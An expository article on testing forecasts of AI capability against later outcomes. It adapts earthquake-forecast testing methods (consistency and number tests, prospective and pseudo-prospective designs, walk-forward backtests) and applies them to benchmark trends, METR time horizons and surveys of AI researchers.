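# Testing forecasts of AI capability against what later happened

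## What a forecast of AI capability claims, and what it means for outcomes to be consistent with it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability are statements about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. They come from surveys of researchers, platforms where the public enters probabilities, and analysts who extend past trends. Most careful forecasts include probabilities, which makes them harder to check. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance was not wrong just because it didn't happen. But an analyst can check whether a set of outcomes is plausible given the stated probabilities.

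In the 2000s, seismologists wrote down exact procedures for testing forecasts against outcomes, in a project called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM). The same procedures suit AI forecasts, but there is little to apply them to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcomes have already been settled.

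### What forecasters predict, and in what form

The simplest forecasts are of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the forecaster predicts the highest score any AI system will have reached on it by a given date.

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how it works. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. It times human engineers on them, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time. For the 29% of tasks whose human timings were missing or unusable, it uses a value supplied by an expert. Each AI system then attempts the tasks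 repeatedly. From the successes and failures, a statistician fits a curve p(t), the probability that the system solves a task whose human time is t. The curve falls as t grows, and the time horizon at probability q is the t at which p(t) = q. For GPT-4, the 50% horizon is about 4 minutes. The horizons on METR's well-known chart are therefore estimates that depend on a fitted curve and the particular tasks used, which matters when someone later treats them as observed outcomes.

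Composite indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, merge many benchmarks into one scale. They cover a wider range of tasks than a time horizon does, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting score is harder to interpret, because a point doesn't correspond to any fixed quantity outside the index.

Some forecasts give a milestone date, the year in which a system will first do some named thing. The wording of the target can move that date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. An event in the 2050s might count as late under the first wording and decades early under the second. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, say that a target is generally of value only if it is well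 specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that a forecast date is meaningful only if the observations behind it are comparable and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

Forecasts of any of these quantities also differ in form, which affects how much an analyst can test. A probability for one event ("70% by the end of 2027") fully specifies the chance of that event by that date, but not by any other date. A distribution over dates gives more to test because it assigns a probability to every year. An interval, such as a range with 90% probability, specifies how often outcomes should fall outside it, but not where they should fall within it. A median date alone gives even less to test, because it specifies only the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening.

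Fitted trends can be the most persuasive forecasts and the least explicit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Russell and Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that programs would pass the top human level in 1997. But a line gives no probabilities until someone states how far the real values may stray from it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from its longer data series that progress on a composite capability scale was 0.42 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.46, and reports that forecasts made this way would have underestimated the latest year's progress. That interval describes how precisely past data determine the slope. A direct test against next year's best system would need a forecast range for that system's capability.

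Two trends can also fit the same past data but give different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) takes data that others read as exponential growth and fits a curve that levels off. It concedes that all its estimates come from the data used for fitting, so later results will have to show which model forecast better. Finally, scenarios describe a sequence of developments, often with dates and often without probabilities.

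Seismologists make a related distinction between predictions and forecasts. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) says that an earthquake prediction names a small region and a short time window in which a major earthquake will occur with very high probability, whereas a forecast assigns probabilities over broader regions and times. "Human-level AI in 2029" is a prediction in this sense. Most of what AI forecasters publish is, or could become, a forecast.

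### The consistency test

A consistency test checks whether the observed outcomes are plausible draws from the forecaster's stated probability distribution. Like any significance test, it starts from a null hypothesis, which the analyst assumes is true until the data make it untenable. Here the null hypothesis is that the forecaster's distribution generated the outcomes. The analyst calculates or simulates how often that distribution would produce different results, then looks at where the actual result falls among them.

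Suppose a forecaster lists twenty AI milestones, gives each a 50% probability of arriving within the year, and treats them as independent. If the forecast is right, the number of arrivals behaves like the number of heads in twenty tosses of a fair coin, so ten are expected. Suppose fourteen arrive. The p-value is the probability, assuming the forecast is right (the null hypothesis), of a result at least as far from ten as the one observed. Fourteen or more arrivals have a probability of 5.8%, and including the equally extreme results of six or fewer brings the p-value to 11.5%. By the usual convention, an analyst rejects a forecast when the p-value is below 5%, so the analyst would not reject this one. With fifteen arrivals, the p-value would have been 4.1% and the analyst would have rejected the forecast.

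With a threshold of this kind, the analyst will sometimes reject a true forecast. Even if the forecaster's 50% probabilities are exactly right, there will be fifteen or more arrivals, or five or fewer, in 4.1% of such years. The analyst controls how often these false rejections happen by choosing the threshold, and has to choose it before the results are in. The RELM group chose 5% in advance.

A test can also fail to reject a wrong forecast, and this error is harder to control. Power is the probability that the test rejects a wrong forecast, and it depends on how wrong the forecast is and how many outcomes there are. The table gives the chance that the test rejects the 50% forecast at the 5% level, for different true probabilities.

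| True probability of each milestone | Chance of rejection, 20 milestones | Chance of rejection, 100 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the forecast is right) | 4% | 4% |
| 60% | 13% | 46% |
| 70% | 42% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99% |

With twenty milestones, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance when the true probability is 70% will pass a test of consistency more often than not. Few AI forecasters have made predictions about close to twenty independent milestones that have since been resolved.

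Passing a consistency test therefore means only that the forecast was not rejected. A single event gives the test very little power, because an outcome can reject a stated probability at the 5% level only if the forecaster gave that outcome a chance of 5% or less. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. These forecasts are very different, but both will pass whether or not AI solves one. If it does, the 30% forecast has a p-value of 0.30, and if it does not, the 81% forecast has a p-value of 0.19.

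Vagueness helps a forecaster in the same way. If a forecast spreads a milestone's date evenly over the forty years from 2027 to 2066, each year gets a probability of 2.5%. A two-sided test at the 5% level then rejects the forecast only if the milestone comes in the first year or the last, and a date in any of the other thirty-eight years counts as consistent. At the other extreme, a single event can refute a forecast that ruled it out completely.

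Earthquake forecasts can also be too vague. Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues (2010) noted in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* that a model can put its highest rates in the right places and still spread its probability too widely. The real earthquakes then fit the model better than earthquakes simulated from it do. They considered such a result suspect but decided not to reject a model because of it.

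Testing is also difficult because forecasters seldom state the whole distribution. The coin example relied on an assumption of independence. RELM's forecasters gave an expected number of earthquakes for each small cell of space and magnitude, and the testers assumed that counts in different cells were independent and followed a Poisson distribution, the standard one for events that occur at random at a fixed average rate. *Some reasoning on the RELM-CSEP likelihood-based tests* (2014) examines what happens when that assumption is false. It simulates earthquakes from a model in which shocks trigger further shocks, then tests the same model on the simulated data. A sound test at the 5% level should reject the model about 5% of the time. For simulated Japanese seismicity over three-month windows, the test that compares total counts rejected it 40% to 50% of the time, and the test based on likelihoods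 rejected it 60% to 75% of the time. If an AI forecaster publishes twenty separate probabilities without saying how the milestones depend on each other, the analyst has to assume how they do, and the test may then reject the forecast because that assumption is wrong.

### Consistency, accuracy and coherence

A forecast can be consistent with the outcomes and still be a poor one. In the earlier example, fourteen of the twenty milestones arrived. A second forecaster had given 90% to each of those fourteen and 10% to each of the other six, and so expected 13.2 arrivals. The total of fourteen is consistent with both forecasts, but only the second forecaster could tell which milestones were likely to arrive. Analysts measure accuracy relative to rival forecasts separately, using scores that reward high probabilities on what happened.

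Bray and Schoenberg describe how a model can fail a consistency test that its rival passes, even if it gave the observed earthquakes a higher probability than the rival did. They cite a comparison of five models in which the one with the highest likelihood had the lowest p-value, and report that such results confused even seismologists well versed in statistics. This happens because each test takes a different model as its null hypothesis, so the p-values measure how well the observations fit each model's own expectations and can't be used to rank the models.

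A separate literature on "consistency checks" tests whether a forecaster's answers cohere logically with one another, without reference to outcomes. For example, a forecaster who gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election has made an error that anyone can see before the vote. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of such errors by the profit a trader could lock in by betting against those probabilities. In its experiments, coherence correlated with accuracy, very closely for some checks. Coherence still can't replace a test against outcomes, because a forecaster who gives a milestone a 1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening is perfectly coherent but may be badly wrong. "Coherence" is the better name for this property, which leaves "consistency" for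 the fit between stated probabilities and outcomes.

### Why seismologists built the tests

The RELM working group formed in 2000 with support from the Southern California Earthquake Center and the United States Geological Survey. Its members had competing ideas about where and how often earthquakes strike California, and they submitted 19 forecasts for a five-year test that began on 1 January 2006. Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues set out the statistical rules in *Earthquake likelihood model testing* (2007). Every model had to cover the whole test region and period in a common format, and give a probability for each earthquake that could occur there, whatever its place, date or size. No model was the accepted default, so each was used in turn as the null hypothesis. A successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), took over the forecasts and the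 testing. By 2018 it was running four centres that tested more than four hundred models and model versions.

Earthquake researchers adopted formal tests in response to the field's many controversies and biased inferences, which peer review could not settle (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*). Large earthquakes are rare and nobody can rerun them, so a researcher who already knows where they struck can always find a pattern that would have predicted them.

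Older tests of earthquake predictions often used chance as the null hypothesis. The analyst held the predictions fixed, simulated random earthquakes, and counted how often luck alone would have produced as many hits. Luen and Stark (2008) argue in *Testing earthquake predictions* that this test is easy to pass because it ignores that predictions may depend on the earthquakes already observed. Earthquakes cluster, so someone who predicts another one after every sizeable earthquake will beat chance because of aftershocks, even without forecasting skill.

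Earthquakes cluster heavily. Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues divided the California record from 1932 to 2004 into 29 periods of two and a half years. The periods averaged 15.45 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more, with a standard deviation of 9.99. A Poisson distribution with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 3.9.

AI milestones have many of the same problems. They are few, and nobody can rerun 2025 to see whether a system would reach a given score again. They also cluster. Sarma and colleagues note that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading laboratories released major new models, each of which briefly took top positions on benchmarks. A single strong model can also pass several thresholds on release, so five milestones may provide only one piece of evidence. A forecaster who predicts a new record just after each record would do well simply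 because records cluster, as would someone who predicts aftershocks after each earthquake.

The differences mostly make AI forecasts harder to test. Magnitude 5 earthquakes recur, and California has many decades of records of them, but an AI system reaches a given level of capability for the first time only once. RELM's five-year forecasts could treat the earthquake rate as constant over the test, whereas AI forecasts are of interest because the quantity they predict is changing. Seismologists also take their outcomes from an earthquake catalogue that everyone accepts beforehand. AI benchmarks, by contrast, often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, which means the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

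A forecast can also change how a technology develops, whereas it has no effect on earthquakes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Moore's law, a curve fitted to the number of transistors on a chip, predicted so well that the semiconductor industry wrote it into its official roadmap. Companies then worked to a schedule that the forecast had helped set.

Each major AI release provides new time horizons and benchmark scores, so analysts can begin testing a trend within months. This is one advantage they have over the CSEP seismologists, who still have to work out how to judge a 50-year earthquake model without waiting 50 years.

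## Which information a forecast may use: retrospective, pseudo-prospective and prospective tests

An analyst can test a forecasting method on past outcomes without waiting for new ones. But if the forecaster already knew those outcomes, or built the method from them, a good fit is little evidence that the method works. The value of a test depends on what the forecaster and the tester had fixed before they saw the data.

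### The three designs

The four things to fix are the model (the formula or procedure that produces the forecast), its parameters, the version of the data, and the resolution rules.

In a prospective test, the forecaster and tester fix all four before the test period begins. For RELM's first experiment, seismologists used only data from before 2006 to forecast California's earthquakes over the following five years. Bray and Schoenberg note that this effectively removes concerns about overfitting, which means tuning a model so closely to past data that it reproduces chance patterns in them. CSEP also separated the testers from the modellers. It supplies the earthquake data, keeps an inventory of the models and publishes the standards for judging them. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues describe such a test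 as having "zero degrees of freedom", because nobody can adjust anything once the outcomes arrive.

In a retrospective test, the forecaster builds the model after the outcomes are known. The forecaster may use them to set the parameters, and the tester can change the rules after a disappointing result.

A pseudo-prospective test imitates a prospective one. The analyst picks a past date, sets aside all later data, rebuilds the forecast from the earlier data and checks it against what followed. This keeps the later data out of the parameters, but the analyst still knows what happened. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) warns that this knowledge can bias modellers, even indirectly. They might, for instance, consider only the kinds of model they know did well.

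| | Retrospective | Pseudo-prospective | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chosen with outcomes known | Chosen with outcomes known | Fixed before the test period |
| Parameters | Often fitted to the test period | Fitted only to data before the cut | Fixed before the test period |
| Data version | Usually today's | Ideally the version available at the cut | Source agreed beforehand |
| Resolution rules | Open to change | Fixed before scoring, with outcomes known | Fixed before the test period |
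| What a good result supports | The model can describe the past | The method would have worked earlier, had someone chosen it then | The forecast held up on outcomes that nobody could have used |

Many AI forecasts fall between these designs. Suppose a forecaster published a date in 2023 and an analyst grades it in 2026. The outcomes can't have influenced the forecast, but if the forecaster left the terms vague, the analyst has to choose a benchmark and a threshold when the results are already known. The test is prospective only for the parts the forecaster wrote down.

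### How later knowledge gets into a test

Information about the outcome enters a retrospective forecast most directly through the model's parameters. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, tested twelve forecasts on data that the modellers had often used for calibration. They cautioned that a pass might show only that a model can fit its own calibration data. A failure is more informative, because it means the model can't fit even the data its makers had.

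Access to later data reversed a comparison between two earthquake forecasting models for California. Helmstetter and colleagues had submitted a model to RELM that was leading the experiment at its halfway point, after twelve earthquakes. Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009), in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, then built an updated version on data up to April 2009, which included those twelve earthquakes. The update gave each one, on (geometric) average, 1.18 times the probability that the original gave it. When they rebuilt the update using only the data available to the original team in August 2005, the factor fell to 0.83. Over twelve earthquakes, the observations are about seven times as likely under the update as under the original with the later data, and about one-ninth as likely without it. Three earthquakes in one area account for the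 shortfall, so this is weak evidence about which model is better.

A forecaster can also choose the trend after seeing the outcome. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends a trend of 0.55 capability units a year to forecast a rise of about 1.65 units by October 2028. A slower trend of, say, 0.4 units a year would mean a rise of 1.2. Either figure could serve in a prospective test if the forecaster committed to it now, along with an error range and a rule for which models count. An analyst who waited until 2028 to choose between them could find a trend that fitted much more easily.

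Data can change too, as when earthquake agencies reprocess their records and add or delete past events. Werner and colleagues encountered this problem in the Californian work when they tried to reproduce the earlier model's results. They concluded that the only way to guarantee reproducibility is to store the data set itself. A test that uses today's version of an old record may let the forecast use corrections that nobody had at the time.

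Leaks from failed attempts are the hardest to detect, because forecasters rarely publish those attempts. If someone tries twenty worthless, independent variants of a model, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test of skill by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A reader who sees only the successful variant will think the chance of a lucky pass was 5%.

When the forecaster is a language model, a further problem is that its training data may include the outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test environment in which AI agents forecast past events and can search only material published before the forecast date. Its designers can also generate questions for new dates, so that the events fall after the models' training cutoffs.

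### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward testing repeats a pseudo-prospective test at several dates. The analyst first fixes the fitting method, the length of each test period and the scoring rule, and then:

1. Cuts the data at a chosen date and sets aside everything later.
2. Fits the model to the data before the cut.
3. Forecasts the next period.
4. Scores the forecast against what happened in that period.
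5. Moves the cut to the end of the period and repeats until the data run out.

*Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) uses pseudo-prospective tests on consecutive 30-day periods starting on 1 January 2000. For each period, the researchers refitted every competing model, simulated 100,000 possible continuations of the earthquake record, and calculated how probable the real earthquakes were under each model.

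The same steps work for an AI trend. Suppose the longest time horizon of any AI system in five successive years is 2, 4, 8, 20 and 60 minutes (invented figures), and an analyst forecasts by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Using only the first three years, in which the horizon doubles every year, the analyst forecasts 16 minutes for year 4. After adding year 4 and refitting the line, the analyst forecasts 40 minutes for year 5. The table compares these forecasts with a line fitted to all five years.

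| Year | Actual horizon | Walk-forward forecast | Line fitted to all five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 minutes | 16 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 51 minutes |

The walk-forward forecasts are 20% and 33% too low. The line fitted to all the data is off by only 10% and 15%, because those data include the acceleration that a forecaster at the time would have missed.

The analyst also has to decide how much old data to keep. An expanding window keeps all of it, whereas a sliding window drops the oldest data as the cut advances. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that older results can make a forecast worse. They tested 19 openly available language models on 12 sets of dated questions and predicted each model's accuracy on the next year's questions from its accuracy on earlier ones. Using only the latest year reduced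 the average error by about a third compared with averaging all previous years. This suggests that the latest value is a tougher reference forecast than the historical average. However, the models stayed fixed while the questions changed, so the result doesn't measure how well anyone can forecast progress from one model to the next.

Hindsight can still influence the choice of method in walk-forward testing. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) therefore treats such experiments as preparation for prospective tests, or a complement to them.

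### What happened to earthquake forecasts fitted to the past

In the updated Californian forecast, the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more was 33.55 every five years. There were 25 from 2004 to 2008. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the probability of 25 or fewer is about 8%, so the forecast passed the number test, which the next section explains. Werner and colleagues then repeated the test on 24 overlapping five-year windows going back to 1981, and the forecast failed in ten of them. Windows containing the large Landers earthquake of 1992 had too many events, and some around the quiet years from 1999 to 2003 had too few. Neighbouring windows share four years of data, so the ten failures aren't independent. But because the forecast was too low for some windows and too high for others, no Poisson forecast could have passed in every window, whatever its mean.

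In response, the team used a wider distribution, the negative binomial, and estimated its variance from records going back to 1932. The revised forecast passed in every window, which they said was to be expected because they had built it from the same data. The retrospective test had revealed a real fault in the original forecast, but it couldn't confirm that the revision fixed it.

In Italy, the retrospective evaluation also revealed plain mistakes. Several modellers had calibrated their forecasts on a different magnitude scale from the one the experiment would use, and so forecast too many earthquakes. The organisers invited new submissions and received fifteen revised forecasts and two new ones. One of the miscalibrated forecasts had ruled out any earthquake above magnitude 6.25 in a part of western Sicily where one of magnitude 6.39 had struck in 1968.

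Some of the Italian models also failed when Werner and colleagues tested them on years before their calibration data. Two forecasts that relied on a catalogue starting in 1981 did well on earthquake locations in decades that overlapped with the catalogue, but failed for 1957–1966 and 1967–1976. Three others, based on local variations in the ratio of small to large earthquakes, often failed because they gave about half the map almost no chance of an earthquake, so a single earthquake there could outweigh good forecasts elsewhere.

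The prospective results were consistent with this. In *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts for Italy*, Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) found that five-year models based on instrumental records and on those local ratios did poorly, while the best ones used information about faults and historical earthquakes. After ten years, Iturrieta and colleagues again found that the best models used fault information, along with catalogues covering more than a century. The rankings stayed stable over the decade.

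Retrospective success was a much worse guide in California. Helmstetter's model had given the best forecast for 2006–2010, and Rhoades and colleagues tried to improve it by combining it with other models. Each hybrid multiplied the Helmstetter rate in each map cell by a factor that increased with the other model's rate there. They fitted these factors to the region's 31 earthquakes of 2006–2010, 22 of which were in southern California. On those same earthquakes, some hybrids did significantly better than the Helmstetter model, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

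*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 16 hybrid models and 6 original ones on the 40 earthquakes of 2011–2020. The table shows how three hybrids compared with the Helmstetter model in each period. The gain is the average difference in log-probability per earthquake, so a gain of 0.5 means the hybrid gave a typical earthquake about 1.65 times the probability that the Helmstetter model did.

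| Data behind the added model | Gain, 2006–2010 (fitted) | Gain, 2011–2020 (new data) |
|---|---|---|
| Plate motions and faults | about 0.25 | about −0.42 |
| Fluctuations in earthquake activity | about 0.25 | about −0.71 |
| Strain in the Earth's crust | about 0.5 | about −0.68 |

On the new data, the last two hybrids gave a typical earthquake only about half the probability that the Helmstetter model did. None of the 22 forecasts was significantly better than that model. The statistical penalty accounted for the number of fitted parameters, but it couldn't account for a relationship that changed over time. Bayona and colleagues mainly blame this instability and the small number of earthquakes used in the fit. Where a rival model gave a low rate, the hybrid usually reduced the Helmstetter rate further, so it scored badly when an earthquake struck there.

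Most of the forecasts also overestimated the number of earthquakes, and all 22 failed the number test under the Poisson assumption. The southern hybrids used a rate of 44 per decade, taken from an active calibration period, but only 13 and 16 earthquakes occurred in the two southern test areas. The whole region had 40, compared with 83 in the 1990s. Even with a wider distribution, only a few forecasts passed. Nearly all the original models had passed the test of location in 2006–2010, but most failed it in the following decade.

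The test wasn't fully prospective. Rhoades and colleagues published their hybrid models in 2014, and eleven of the forty earthquakes had happened by the end of that year. The models weren't fitted to those eleven, but for them the test is closer to pseudo-prospective. The decade also had no large earthquakes on the main known faults, which may have put models based on faults and crustal strain at a disadvantage.

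### Backtests of AI benchmark forecasts

AI forecasters usually call a test on past data a backtest, a term from finance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a backtest to compare six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two methods predicted scores directly, one from training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), as Owen (2024) had done, and one from release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general capability from compute or release date, and then predicted the benchmark score from that measure.

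One measure of general capability was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarises what a model's scores on several benchmarks have in common. The researchers assumed that general capability has a straight-line relationship with date or compute, and that the benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases.

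They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. For these full forecasts, they counted errors only for models at the frontier, meaning that no earlier model (or, for the compute methods, no model with less compute) had scored higher. The table gives the root-mean-square error over six benchmarks, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

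| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was therefore off by about eight percentage points. The errors are noisy because few models were at the frontier. The comparison ranks six trend methods but does not show how much any of them improves on a forecast of no change. A strict backtest would also need the Elo ratings as they stood at each cutoff because, as Pimpale and colleagues note, an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the models in the rating pool.

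The published forecasts used the second-best method, which predicts Elo rating from date and then score from Elo rating, because Elo ratings were available for almost all publicly available frontier models. These forecasts covered tasks that AI agents carry out over many steps, whereas the backtest used general language-model benchmarks. The backtest error of 0.095 is therefore not a measured error for the published forecasts.

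Those forecasts, made in early 2025, were for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they were 54% for agents using a simple set-up and 87% for the best set-ups. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they were 55% and 66%. Now that January 2026 has passed, analysts can compare these figures with outcomes, but they have to keep the two kinds of forecast apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. Checking the 54% forecast against a public leaderboard would therefore mix results from different set-ups. To test that forecast fairly, analysts would need to run a new model with the original tools and limits, which were 50 messages and two million tokens per attempt.

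A low error one step ahead also doesn't guarantee a low error further ahead. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the capability of new models by comparing them in pairs with older reference models. For models from early 2026, the error on science questions was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. These aren't forecast errors in the usual sense, because the method is applied to models that already exist. But a backtest that always predicts the next group of models wouldn't detect this kind of increase in error, and AI milestones are often forecast much further ahead.

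### A proposed audit from finance

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) proposes applying methods from quantitative finance to forecasts of artificial general intelligence. The book is self-published and has not been peer-reviewed. Saks, who builds automated trading systems, describes creating six or seven strategies that looked spectacular on past data and then failed under proper testing.

The proposal borrows walk-forward testing and a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio from finance. A Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average excess return by its variability. The deflated version tests whether the best strategy's ratio is higher than luck would produce, given how many strategies the trader tried. The best of 200 worthless strategies, for example, would typically have a measured ratio about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Saks adapts this correction to widen the intervals around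 AI forecasts, arguing that forecasters also try many versions of a model before publishing one.

Saks identifies places where hindsight could have entered well-known forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's median estimate of when transformative AI would arrive moved from about 2052 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022. She had changed the weights on the estimate's components, among other things, without a rule fixed in advance. For METR's time horizons, Saks distinguishes between testing the measurement and testing the trend. When METR enlarged its task set by a third and re-evaluated the same models, the doubling time stayed about the same, which supports the measurement but doesn't test a projection to later models.

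Saks also preregistered a prediction that the method would widen the interval of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of AI progress by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. Saks reports this as a failure and attributes it to a threshold chosen by intuition, but maintains that the method worked correctly. No factor could have shown whether the method works. That would require checking whether the widened intervals contain later outcomes about as often as they should.

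The larger difficulty, which Saks acknowledges, is that the financial correction assumes independent returns from a stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and AI progress meets neither condition. The correction also needs the number of versions the forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely disclose and often couldn't count. Walk-forward testing can run without that number or those assumptions. But its past errors are a guide to future ones only if the process hasn't changed too much, and the Californian hybrids failed even though the earthquake data they were fitted to ran until just before the test began.

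## Counting how many predicted milestones were reached

The simplest consistency test compares the number of events that happened with the number the forecaster expected. Seismologists call it the number test, or N-test. The result doesn't depend on which events happened, so the analyst needs only the forecast probability of each possible total.

### Events that can happen repeatedly

Some events, such as earthquakes or new record scores on a leaderboard, can happen many times in one period. For each kind of event i, the forecaster gives an expected number, λᵢ. If the counts are independent and Poisson, as RELM's testers assumed, their total N is also Poisson, with mean Λ = Σλᵢ. The probability of exactly k events is then e^(−Λ) Λ^k / k!.

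Suppose n events occur. The analyst calculates two tail probabilities:

- δ₁ = P(N ≥ n), the chance of at least as many events as occurred
- δ₂ = P(N ≤ n), the chance of at most as many

A very small δ₁ suggests that the forecast was too low, and a very small δ₂ suggests that it was too high. To keep false rejections to 5% overall, the analyst rejects the forecast if either is below 2.5%. The two add up to more than 100% because both include the observed count.

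Suppose a forecaster expects six new records in a year. The forecast passes if eleven occur, because δ₁ is 4.3%, but fails if twelve occur, because δ₁ drops to 2.0%. It also passes if only two occur, because δ₂ is 6.2%, but fails if only one does, because δ₂ is 1.7%. Any total from two to eleven is therefore consistent with the forecast.

### Milestones that happen once

Let Xᵢ be 1 if milestone i is reached by the deadline and 0 if it isn't, and let pᵢ be the probability the forecaster gave to reaching it by then. The number of milestones reached, N = ΣXᵢ, has mean Σpᵢ. Because Xᵢ² equals Xᵢ, the variance of each Xᵢ is pᵢ − pᵢ², or pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the milestones are independent, the variance of N is the sum of these variances, Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

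If five milestones have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean number reached is 2.5 and the variance is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.85. The chance that all five are reached is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.0095. The analyst finds the whole distribution by adding one milestone at a time. After adding a milestone with probability p, the new chance that exactly k are reached is (1 − p) times the old chance of k, plus p times the old chance of k − 1.

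| Number that arrive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9% | 12.2% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 12.2% | 0.9% |

The test rejects this forecast only if none of the milestones arrive or all of them do.

Simulation gives the same answer and is easier to adapt. For each milestone, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the milestone as reached if the number is below p. It totals the milestones reached, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports how often the simulated total was at least as extreme as the real one. In this example, all five milestones would be reached in about 95 of the 10,000 runs, give or take 10.

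A Poisson distribution would be a poor approximation. With a mean of 2.5, it gives a 10.9% chance of five or more milestones being reached, which is over ten times the true figure and includes totals of six or more, which are impossible. The approximation works well only when every milestone's probability is small.

### What surveyed researchers expected by 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts milestones reached to test forecasts from two surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the first in 2016, and Zhang's team ran the second, mostly in autumn 2019. Both asked when AI would reach milestones such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

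To find out how many milestones the researchers expected by 1 January 2022, the team had to turn their answers into probabilities for that date. Each respondent had given three points for a milestone, either the probability of reaching it within three set periods or the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The team then:

1. Fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for waiting times with two parameters, to each respondent's three points.
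2. Took the median of each parameter across respondents, which gave one curve per milestone.
3. Read off the probability that the milestone would arrive by 1 January 2022.
4. Drew each milestone as reached or not reached with that probability, independently of the others, and added up the arrivals.
5. Repeated the draw 10,000 times to get the distribution of totals.

| Survey | Expected number | 95% interval | Number reached |
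|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

The two milestones were poker, where a program called Pluribus beat top players in July 2019, and Atari games, where DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark in March 2020. The 2019 survey left out poker because AI had already won. Both rows of the table therefore depend on the Atari result and aren't independent evidence.

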